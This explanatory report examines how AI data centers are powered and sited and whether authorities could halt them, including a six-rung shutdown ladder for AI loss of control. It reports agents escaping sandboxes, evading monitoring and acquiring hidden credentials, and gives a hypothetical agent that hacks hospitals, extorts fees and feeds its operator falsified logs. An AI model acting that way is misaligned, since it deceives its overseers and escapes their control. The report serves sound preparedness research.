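# Where AI data centers are built and powered, and whether they can be halted in a crisis

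## What has to stop when an AI data center is halted?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that train and run AI models. Many data centers now draw 100 to 500 megawatts or more, and developers have proposed AI training campuses of one to two gigawatts, according to the draft *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026) from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

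Because AI data centers need so much electricity, one proposed safety measure is to cut the power if an AI system becomes dangerous. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), observes that people often discuss a power cut as the last resort, but few understand how authorities would carry one out. A halt means that the computing at a site stops and stays stopped until someone with authority restarts it. Grid disconnection means cutting the site off from the public electricity network, which leaves the computers running if the site has working backup power.

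### From the grid to the chips

Transmission lines carry electricity to a large site at more than 100 kilovolts. Sites of 100 megawatts or more need their own substation, according to *Data Center Power*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional association. A main transformer at the substation lowers the voltage to between 13.8 and 34.5 kilovolts, and smaller transformers near the computer halls lower it again to a few hundred volts.

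The current then passes through an automatic transfer switch, which connects the load to either the grid or the site's long-term backup, usually diesel generators. It next reaches the uninterruptible power supply (UPS). In what is probably the most common design today, the UPS converts alternating current to direct current and back again, and a battery permanently connected between the two conversions takes over without a gap when the grid fails. Power distribution units, which work as switchboards, then feed the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. A single rack of AI chips can draw 120 kilowatts, and manufacturers plan racks of up to a megawatt for 2027, according to *Electromagnetic Transient Modeling of Large Data Centers for Grid-Level Studies* (Ross and Follum, 2026), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

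When the grid supply fails, the batteries have to take over almost at once, because manufacturers design most server hardware to survive about 20 milliseconds without voltage. The batteries can typically carry the full load for several minutes. The generators need more than five seconds to start, and the site then moves its load onto them gradually. The site no longer draws power from the grid, but everything inside keeps running except equipment that the designers classed as non-critical.

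Engineers also duplicate much of this chain. Ross and Follum describe large data centers as rows of repeated blocks of several megawatts each, with two incoming feeds per block and UPS units often in pairs. Each duplicate helps keep the computers running through a fault, but it is also another path that an operator has to disconnect to halt the site. Some new data centers, notably Meta's, put batteries in the racks instead of using a large central UPS. NERC notes that some AI training sites can tolerate more downtime than a bank or a cloud service, and have no redundant backup for a significant portion of their load. Disconnecting such a site from the grid would come close to halting it.

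The chips also depend on cooling and a network. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which air handlers, pumps and chillers must carry out of the building. Cooling accounts for less than a tenth of the load at efficient sites and as much as 25 to 30 percent at some with closed liquid cooling. It usually has its own power distribution, and operators of AI sites increasingly put it behind a UPS too, because even a short interruption is risky when chips are expensive and densely packed. The network links servers to one another and to the outside world. If the outside link is cut, the chips keep computing but whatever runs on them can no longer reach anyone outside, and this containment is enough for some purposes.

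The people who control these supports do not always know what the servers are computing. In a colocation data center, the owner rents space, power and cooling to several customers, who run their own servers. The owner does not know what tasks those servers perform, so the person who can cut the power may not know which racks need to be halted.

### Training, inference and weights

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, called model weights, until it performs well. They may then refine it in a further stage called post-training. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or carry out a task as an agent, is called inference.

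During training, processors must constantly exchange results with very little delay. Ross and Follum explain that developers therefore cannot keep spreading the chips over a wider area, and instead pack ever more power into each rack. Inference, or running the trained model, needs far less compute per copy. Colgan and colleagues conclude that the sites able to run a dangerous system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those able to produce one. The model's weights are stored in a file, so anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model, whatever happens to the data center that trained it.

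### Stopping a building, a system or an activity

Public debate tends to put three aims under the one phrase "kill switch", and they call for different tools.

The easiest halt to picture is shutting down a whole building. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, called a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but considered a global one almost impossible (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, *Scientific American*, September 2026). Shutting down a building also stops everything else running in it, including the work of customers who have nothing to do with the emergency.

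Stopping an AI system means ending every running copy of it, wherever the copies are, ideally without shutting down the data centers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) pointed out that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to stop AI systems in this way. The German broadcaster DW explained that it would have a company disable or throttle several technical processes rather than use a physical switch.

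The most ambitious aim is to stop a kind of activity everywhere, such as training models above a certain size. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe this as a task for governments acting together, which would track chips, gather them in registered data centers and inspect those sites. They distinguish the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict inference and post-training, because a ban on training does little about a dangerous model that already exists.

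Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the others. An operator can halt a building while the same model keeps running in another state, and a developer can withdraw a model worldwide without cutting power to any data center. Cutting power directly stops only the building. It helps stop the system or the activity to the extent that either runs in a few known places.

### The crises in which someone might want a halt

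In a loss of control, human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major incidents by September 2026 in which AI agents escaped their sandboxes, the closed software environments meant to contain them, though it objected that the word "rogue" misleadingly attributes human traits to software. A halt has to stop every copy of the system faster than new copies can be made. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) noted that if authorities needed a court order, the agent might have moved elsewhere before they got it. Axios reported that OpenAI overhauled its response system after agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. The company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Even a fast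 procedure needs an agreed trigger, but *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response.

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for instance in a large cyberattack. Stopping misuse can often be very narrow in scope. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists measures such as blocking the user's internet address or restricting access to the model. An attack in progress may call for action within minutes, but the account, the provider and the hardware all have owners whom the authorities can order to act. Cutting power to the whole site would make sense only if the narrow measures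 failed.

In a grid emergency, when demand threatens to exceed supply, the grid operator needs to cut demand, sometimes within seconds, regardless of which computations are affected. NERC notes that utilities may include data centers in automatic schemes that disconnect load when voltage or frequency falls too far. In slower emergencies, data centers can be told to draw less power from the grid, or none, for a time, which is called curtailment. A data center can comply fully by switching to its own generators and continue computing without a pause. The power industry's tools for grid emergencies therefore do not automatically work for someone who wants to stop the computing.

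A fire or attack calls for the most complete stop. Firefighters need all the power off, including backup, before they go in, whatever the servers are doing. On March 1, 2026, objects that Amazon did not identify struck one of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, on a day of Iranian missile and drone attacks in the area. The fire department shut off power to the facility and its generators, according to a company notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The strike came at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, and at 9:41 a.m. the company was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on, according to an update reproduced in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by ‘objects’* (2026) reports that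 authorities eventually cut power to two clusters. This was a full halt, including the need for official permission to restart. But the firefighters had an undisputed reason to act, were at the building, and did not need to find out where else its software was running.

### The Brown University ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to loss of control in six escalating steps. They put cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most costly.

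| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on infrastructure outside the developer's control |
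| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

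There is some evidence of trouble on the lowest rungs. Colgan and colleagues cite signs from testing that agents may be able to get around monitoring, and cases in which agents acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about.

Grid disconnection matters only if every earlier measure has failed, and the white paper gives four ways this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to act. The AI system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people responsible may not agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. Colgan and colleagues argue that disconnection can't be dismissed by multiplying four small probabilities, because the failures could share a cause. A capable system could produce all four by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown, or by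 feeding them false data.

The white paper deliberately uses a modest example. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospital systems and utilities, creates new credentials for itself and begins to extract payments presented as consulting fees. The firm doesn't notice because the agent gives it falsified logs. The original developer has no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware. The white paper argues that officials might simply ignore legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency, but would have to work within the law in a case of this size. In its assessment, the law offers no quick way to cut the power. The white paper concedes that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself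 elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

The rungs are ordered by cost and precision, not strength. Grid disconnection is the top rung, but at a site with good backup power it achieves less than the operator's own shutdown, two rungs below. The fire in the Emirates does not fit the scheme neatly, because a public authority carried out a facility-level shutdown on the spot, including the generators.

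In CSET's explainer, Feldgoise and colleagues describe levels of intervention that run from the hardware and the building up to software and communications, with narrow and broad options at every level. A network measure can block a single address or sever connections among many, and an infrastructure measure can disconnect one chip or an entire data center. Every level also has one or more owners, the parties with the technical control to carry out an order, and they may not be the company that built the AI. Whoever gives the order must therefore know where the incident originates, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure and how to reach them. In the white paper's scenario, the developer, the deploying firm and the colocation operator each hold part of that information.

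### What differs from site to site

How these measures would work at a site depends partly on where it is and how much it relies on the grid. Location determines whose law applies, which utility and emergency services could act, and whether a government can reach the site at all. Reliance on the grid determines what a utility can achieve. Disconnecting a training campus with little backup power would stop most of its computing, while disconnecting a conventional data center would start its backup generators.

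On-site power plants that supply a data center in normal operation leave the utility even less able to halt it, and give whoever runs the plants the means to do so. The distinction between these plants and backup generators is already becoming less clear. Operators traditionally ran their generators only after the site had disconnected from the grid, but Ross and Follum report a recent trend for on-site generation to join the grid's pool of generators and support the grid during shortages.

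According to NERC, several data centers in built-up areas may share one substation, sometimes with an office park or a distribution center. Disconnecting the whole substation would also cut power to these neighbors, which may not have generators as the data center does.

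## Where is AI compute being built?

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and American companies own most of it. The exact share is uncertain because no public register lists every AI data center. Researchers estimate it from satellite images, permits and company statements, and much of that work comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware.

### Shares by country and by owner

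*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the fullest breakdown by country, dating from April 2025. It analyzed more than 500 systems and put about 75 percent of their combined performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Newer counts cover what companies are building or proposing. BloombergNEF's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* found 23.1 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction worldwide, with 15.9 gigawatts (69 percent) in the United States. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that North America's share of proposals for sites above 100 megawatts fell from 80 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in the first half of 2026, while the share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 percent. Construction may be spreading to more regions, though many proposed sites are never built.

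Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies, known as hyperscalers, all use some of their chips themselves, and most of the companies rent out the rest. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. An order to halt an OpenAI or Anthropic model would therefore usually involve the owner of the chips as well as the developer.

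Neither share measures where the chips are located. American hyperscalers often build abroad, and Epoch's ownership figures count chips by owner, regardless of location.

### The largest campuses

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the capacity needed for the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The table lists the five largest sites and gives each one's computing capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

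| Site | Location | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Atlanta area, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

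These five sites account for 28 percent of the IT power in the database. Each is in a different state and has a different owner. Companies other than the owner often use the sites. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of New Carlisle, and it lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2.

The ranking changes quickly. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. The largest campus now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, and Epoch expects New Carlisle to grow to 1,925 megawatts that year. Epoch found that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. All of these numbers are estimates, and Epoch's figure for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

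### Texas, Northern Virginia and the Midwest

Texas has 15 of the sites Epoch covers, more than any other state. Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. Epoch notes that many new sites cluster near major power infrastructure and fiber networks in the Midwest and South.

Epoch's count understates the importance of Northern Virginia. Loudoun County, outside Washington, has the world's densest concentration of data centers, which grew up around internet exchanges and cloud services long before the AI boom. Epoch mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach about 100 megawatts, so it leaves out many of these older data centers. Some of them could still run a trained model if their owners installed suitable chips.

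Developers in the Midwest have put very large campuses both in small towns such as New Carlisle and in established business parks. While studying Meta's Prometheus in the New Albany Business Park, near Columbus, Epoch's researchers found Amazon and Microsoft data centers they had not previously recorded.

### What decides where a site goes

Developers usually choose sites first for electricity, and above all for how soon they can get it. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, but a grid connection can take much longer. DC Hub's *Annual Report · 2026* (2026), from a commercial data center directory, gives a median wait of 18 months in SPP, on the central plains, 36 in Texas, 48 in PJM, which includes Virginia and Ohio, and more than 60 in MISO, which covers much of the Midwest. These figures are rough, but if they are even approximately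 right, a developer in most regions can finish a building well before the grid can supply it.

A developer near a gas pipeline can help close that gap by generating electricity on site while waiting for a grid connection. Satellite images of Stargate Abilene show gas turbines next to the data center. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that sites that start this way almost always connect to the grid eventually.

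A gigawatt campus also needs a larger plot of land than most cities have available, because it has to fit rows of buildings, a substation, cooling equipment and generators. Satellite images of Amazon's data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, showed a large area of freshly cleared ground.

Tax matters in choosing a site because the chips cost more than the building. Epoch estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and network equipment. Texas has exempted qualifying data centers from its 6.25 percent state sales tax, which would be about $1.6 billion on $26 billion of equipment. Governor Greg Abbott recommended ending the exemption in June 2026, according to a headline in The Gilmer Mirror's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). Local governments also offer tax breaks, such as the abatement agreement for the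 Goodnight data center in Texas.

Network delay hardly limits how far from a city models can be trained, because nearly all the time-sensitive traffic in training runs between chips on the same campus. But inference serves people and other software, which may be far away. Light in a fiber takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 1,500 kilometers and back. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer wouldn't notice that delay, but it can matter in a voice conversation or when an agent makes hundreds of short requests to a distant database. Businesses that already keep their data in a city's cloud data centers also have a reason to run models there.

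Together these pressures push training toward places with available power, cheap land and willing governments, while much inference stays near cities. But three of the five largest sites are also in or near cities, namely Memphis, Columbus and Atlanta. Large campuses can also run more than training. Epoch points out that a facility can run many workloads at once, and a company can switch its training chips to inference when it needs to.

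A site's purpose can also change. Meta's Prometheus opened in 2017 as a conventional data center and switched to frontier AI work in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). It is now one of the five largest AI sites, but a list made in 2024 would not have included it.

### Why the Texas queue overstates what will be built

Many forecasts of data center growth start from interconnection queues, the lists of projects waiting for approval to connect to a grid. The best-known queue belongs to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state and tracks large loads (customers of 75 megawatts or more).

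The queue grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. In April 2026, a batch of requests from one utility, Oncor, pushed it past 410, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026). ERCOT's *Assessing The Grid* (2026) gives the latest official figure, about 474 gigawatts as of June 2026, roughly 90 percent of it for data centers. The Texas grid's record demand is 85.5 gigawatts, set in August 2023, according to an ERCOT fact sheet (2026).

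Very little of this demand exists yet. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* broke down ERCOT's count for April 2026, when requests totaled 445.8 gigawatts.

| Stage | Gigawatts | Share of the queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to draw power, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
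| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Nearly three quarters of the requested power had not reached an engineering study. ERCOT suspects that some customers have asked for connections in several places but built in only one. Others ask for power without firm plans to build, and GlobeSt calls their projects "phantom data centers". The 225 new requests in 2025 overwhelmed a process designed for 40 to 50 projects, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). ERCOT considers the demand forecasts it produces from these requests to be wrong.

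In June 2026, Texas regulators approved a process called Batch Zero to separate real projects from speculative ones. ERCOT will study qualifying projects together instead of one at a time, and developers must provide technical data and show that they control the land and have made a financial commitment. The state's utilities also apply their own tests. AEP Texas reported 41 gigawatts of contracted additions through 2030 that comply with the state's new large-load law. A signed contract is better evidence that a project will be built than a place in the queue, although AEP warns that the timing depends on available resources.

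The queue also undercounts data centers, because it omits those whose developers never request a grid connection. Uptime Institute found that developers of the largest proposed data centers still plan to generate all their own power.

### Pauses in Texas and Virginia

Local and state governments have begun to slow construction. On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the ERCOT grid and paused new data center connections during the audit. Projects that do not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center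 Load*).

ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (KWBU, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026) and aimed to deliver its findings by December 10 (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026). The first 300 projects in line, 90% of them data centers, have to wait until the middle of the month (Inside Climate News, *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*).

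In Virginia, Loudoun County's board voted in September 2026 to pause new data center applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Restrictions in both the industry's oldest hub and its fastest-growing one, Texas, give developers more reason to consider building in other states or abroad, or generating their own power.

The Texas order shows how much leverage a state has over a data center before it connects to the grid. The governor's instruction held up tens of gigawatts within days, but it did not shut down any operating site. The audit may make a later halt easier because it covers each project's ownership and planned on-site generation, which officials would need to know in an emergency.

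### Sites abroad and whose law reaches them

The government of the country where a data center stands has the most direct control over it. Its police and firefighters can enter the building, its regulators oversee the local utility, and its courts can order the operator to act. Other governments have to work through the companies involved. American authorities, for instance, can give an American cloud company orders about its overseas servers because the company has managers and assets in the United States, but they cannot send an inspector to the building without the host country's consent.

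Amazon needed official permission to restart its data center in the United Arab Emirates after the March fire. Newer projects in the Gulf divide control among more parties. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The United States has influence over such a site before the chips are delivered, because it controls exports of the advanced chips the site needs. Once the chips are running, a halt depends on the American operators or the Emirati authorities.

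Southeast Asia also has very large sites. DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia, had 473 megawatts of IT power and ranked fifth in the world in an earlier edition of Epoch AI's database. If a foreign company rents servers at a site like this, Malaysian law governs the site, but the company may answer to another government.

An American order would have little practical force in China. Epoch AI notes that most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, although these companies can also rent computing power abroad. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the few Chinese sites that outsiders have measured closely. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the campus has 170 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips. That is about a seventh of Colossus 2's power but only an eighteenth of its compute, so power alone is a poor guide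 to a site's compute when the chips differ.

China's total AI compute is hard to establish. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which suggests a large gap with the United States. But only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version of Epoch's database were Chinese, and GLOBAÏA's *The Build-out* (2026) attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than a lack of building. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless cloud providers have to check their customers' identities.

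### Large sites are visible, small ones often are not

A large AI data center is difficult to hide. Epoch's researchers distinguish one from a warehouse or factory by the combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. In the United States, diesel generators normally require an air quality permit, which can reveal their number and capacity.

These permits can also show which sites have too little backup power to keep everything running if they lose grid power. Epoch finds that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers.

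A government that wanted to stop frontier training could therefore start with a fairly short list of known sites, most of them in the United States and controlled by a few companies. The list would still have gaps, because Epoch often cannot tell who is using a data center or how much of it they are using. Developers and cloud companies keep many of their rental agreements secret, and satellite images can show that a campus is running but not whose model is running there.

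Finding every place that could run a finished model is much harder. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is mostly in buildings that Epoch has not identified or does not track. Sites below 100 megawatts attract less news coverage, and some designs are hard to identify from above. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

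Many smaller data centers are also being built. The 831 construction sites in BloombergNEF's count average 28 megawatts each, and those outside the Americas average only about 11. Not all of them will hold AI chips, but even a small site could run a very large model. Ten megawatts of IT power would supply about 80 of today's 120-kilowatt AI racks, and a single rack can hold a complete copy of such a model. Most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. To find one model among all these machines, officials would need cloud companies' customer records more than satellite images.

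## What happens when a data center loses its grid connection?

Once officials have found the site they want to halt, the utility can disconnect it from the grid by opening a circuit breaker, but the computers should keep running if the data center has full backup power. Faults and fires have already cut data centers off from the grid, so there is some evidence of how reliably the computers keep running, and for how long.

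### From the first dip to the generators

Most grid disturbances are very brief. A short circuit on a transmission line, which engineers call a fault, lowers the voltage nearby until protective equipment isolates the line. During a series of faults in Virginia in July 2024, voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds at a time, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. Servers need the voltage back within milliseconds, so the UPS has to act before anyone knows whether the grid will recover.

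The next step depends on the type of uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Some data centers have central battery units of two to five megawatts, and others have small battery units of three to four kilowatts in each rack. Both kinds carry the load through the dip and return it to the grid once the voltage is back to normal, so the grid operator sees only a brief drop in demand. A rotary UPS stores energy in a spinning flywheel. It moves the load to the flywheel at once and starts a diesel engine before the flywheel runs down. Staff typically have to return the load to the grid by hand, even if the grid recovered within a second.

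If the voltage stays down, the site's controls start the generators, which settle at the right voltage and frequency and then take over the load. The transfer typically takes less than 30 seconds, according to slides by Priddle of Black & White Engineering. The batteries last longer than that, which leaves some time to deal with a generator that fails to start.

Cooling may have less protection than the servers. Where the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) feeds only the IT equipment, pumps and chillers have no power until the generators take over, while the chips continue to produce heat. *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes*, an Uptime Institute briefing (Smolaks, 2026), discusses larger UPS systems that would cover the entire data center.

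The site then runs on diesel until staff reconnect it. They have to do this gradually, because a large load that returns all at once can also disturb the grid. NERC recommends that grid operators' agreements with large customers limit how fast those customers may reconnect. Smolaks adds that recharging the batteries further raises demand when the sites return.

### Why 1,500 megawatts left the Virginia grid in 2024

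At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia and caused a permanent fault. Many faults clear by themselves, so utilities commonly use equipment that tries to restore a line automatically. In this case, the equipment tried three times from each end. The first attempts from the two ends coincided, so the original fault and the six attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds.

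A UPS can carry servers through dips like these, but many of the data centers also had a control that counted the dips. NERC found that such controls typically switch the site to backup power after three dips within one minute. The site then stays on backup power until staff reconnect it manually. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a NERC presentation, calls this approach "3 strikes you're out". It protects the data center if repeated dips are the start of a longer outage.

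The six dips together lasted about a third of a second. At the third, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centers.

NERC established that the data centers' own protection and controls, not any utility, had disconnected them from the grid. The grid operators had not expected to lose so much demand at once, since they had traditionally planned for the sudden failure of a large power plant.

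Data centers are designed to disconnect from an unreliable grid and continue on their own power. If a utility opens the breaker to halt a site like the one in this episode, the site's controls will switch it to its own power, just as they would in an accidental outage.

### The larger event of July 2026

On February 17, 2025, the same area's grid again lost about 1,500 megawatts of load, according to PJM, which operates the grid from Washington to Chicago. The loss on July 22, 2026 was more than twice as large and was the largest PJM had ever experienced.

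*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. Dominion found that a conductor had pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let a joint overheat. The line tripped at 7:56:09 a.m., and automatic equipment tried several times to restore it. Within 24 seconds of the trip, 2,970 megawatts of data center load had left the grid.

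This loss caused a second one. With so much less power flowing through the lines, the voltage rose, which led more data centers to switch to backup power. The grid lost another 1,099 megawatts of load at 7:57:40. Dominion put the total at about 3,870 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two losses. Its load had fallen by 22 percent in about a minute.

Not every data center reacted. Dominion's two big clusters, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, have a combined maximum load of about 6,400 megawatts, and the lost load was equivalent to about 60 percent of that. Even neighboring sites can respond differently to the same fault, depending on their equipment and settings.

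The line tripped repeatedly in the seconds before the first wave, a pattern similar to that of 2024. But the preliminary findings attribute the transfer to poor "ride-through", the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance, and do not mention counting controls. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said that the utility's equipment had cleared the fault normally and that the data centers were "disconnecting too early".

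The customers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes, whereas most of the load in 2024 took hours to return. The data centers decided when to return in both cases, but after a deliberate disconnection the utility would decide, because it could keep its own breaker open.

### What a sudden disconnection does to everyone else

Power plants keep producing for a time after demand disappears. On July 22 the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092, and PJM's net flow of power to neighboring grids jumped from about 2,100 to 5,300 megawatts in 30 seconds. Operators reduced generation and lowered the voltage, and PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes. McLaughlin reported for Reuters that people in Northern Virginia noticed flickering lights and strange noises from refrigerators and air conditioners.

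A government that disconnected many data centers at once would also cause a sudden drop in demand, which could destabilize the grid. The Texas grid operator estimates that suddenly losing more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand could put its system at risk of failure, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026). Virginia lost more demand than that in 2026, but PJM is part of a much larger interconnected system, while the Texas grid is mostly separate from its neighbors. Disconnecting several gigawatt campuses safely would mean doing it in stages while power plants reduced their output, so a regional cut would take longer than opening a single breaker.

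Regulators are now trying to keep data centers connected during short grid disturbances. Smolaks reports that ERCOT adopted rules requiring this in July 2026 for new Texas sites above 75 megawatts, although some data center operators dispute its authority to do so. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for data centers by December 31, 2026, and PJM expects that in 2027 NERC will add requirements for staying connected during disturbances.

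These rules address brief dips, so a site could still switch to its generators if the utility disconnected it permanently. NERC's draft rules would require the owner and operator of each site of at least 50 megawatts, connected at 100 kilovolts or more, to register. This might make a halt easier because officials would have a list of whom to call.

Some of the technical fixes would make sites harder to stop by cutting the power. For example, a UPS that covers the cooling as well as the servers would keep both running when the grid connection is lost. *Mitigating Data Center Impact on Grid Stability* (Talukdar, Marti et al., 2026) tests a design that combines large batteries with controls that respond to the depth and length of a voltage dip instead of just counting dips. In a real-time simulation of the 2024 faults, the site returned to its normal grid demand within 100 milliseconds of the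 voltage recovering, and its servers ran without interruption. Verrus, the company behind the design, supported the work and employs four of the seven researchers.

### Did the computers keep running?

Grid measurements cannot show whether servers kept running during the Virginia events, because a data center that has switched to generators looks the same on a utility's meter as one whose servers have all crashed. After the 2024 event, NERC learned from the owners that they had transferred their loads to backup power. Dominion described the 2026 event in the same way. Neither account gives the number of servers that stopped, if any did.

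Most of the computing probably continued, since the sites' equipment is designed to keep it running. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary in POWER magazine, Savalia (2026) considers the transfer a success from the point of view of the people inside the building. Still, some of the missing load may have been cooling equipment that paused or servers without backup that shut off.

At 11:49 p.m. on March 20, 2025, the North Hyde substation in west London lost all supply after a transformer caught fire, and more than 71,000 customers lost power. Three of them were large data centers run by Ark, Virtus and CyrusOne, and all three kept operating on their own generators, according to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system.

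The local network company asked the three sites to stay disconnected, or to draw no more than one megawatt each, until engineers had re-energized one of the substation's transformers. They did so at 12:55 a.m. on March 22, about 25 hours after the outage began. The data centers told the review that they stayed on backup until they were satisfied that the grid could meet their full demand. The review does not report exactly how long the generators ran, but the request and the sites' replies suggest that backup power carried most of the load for about a day.

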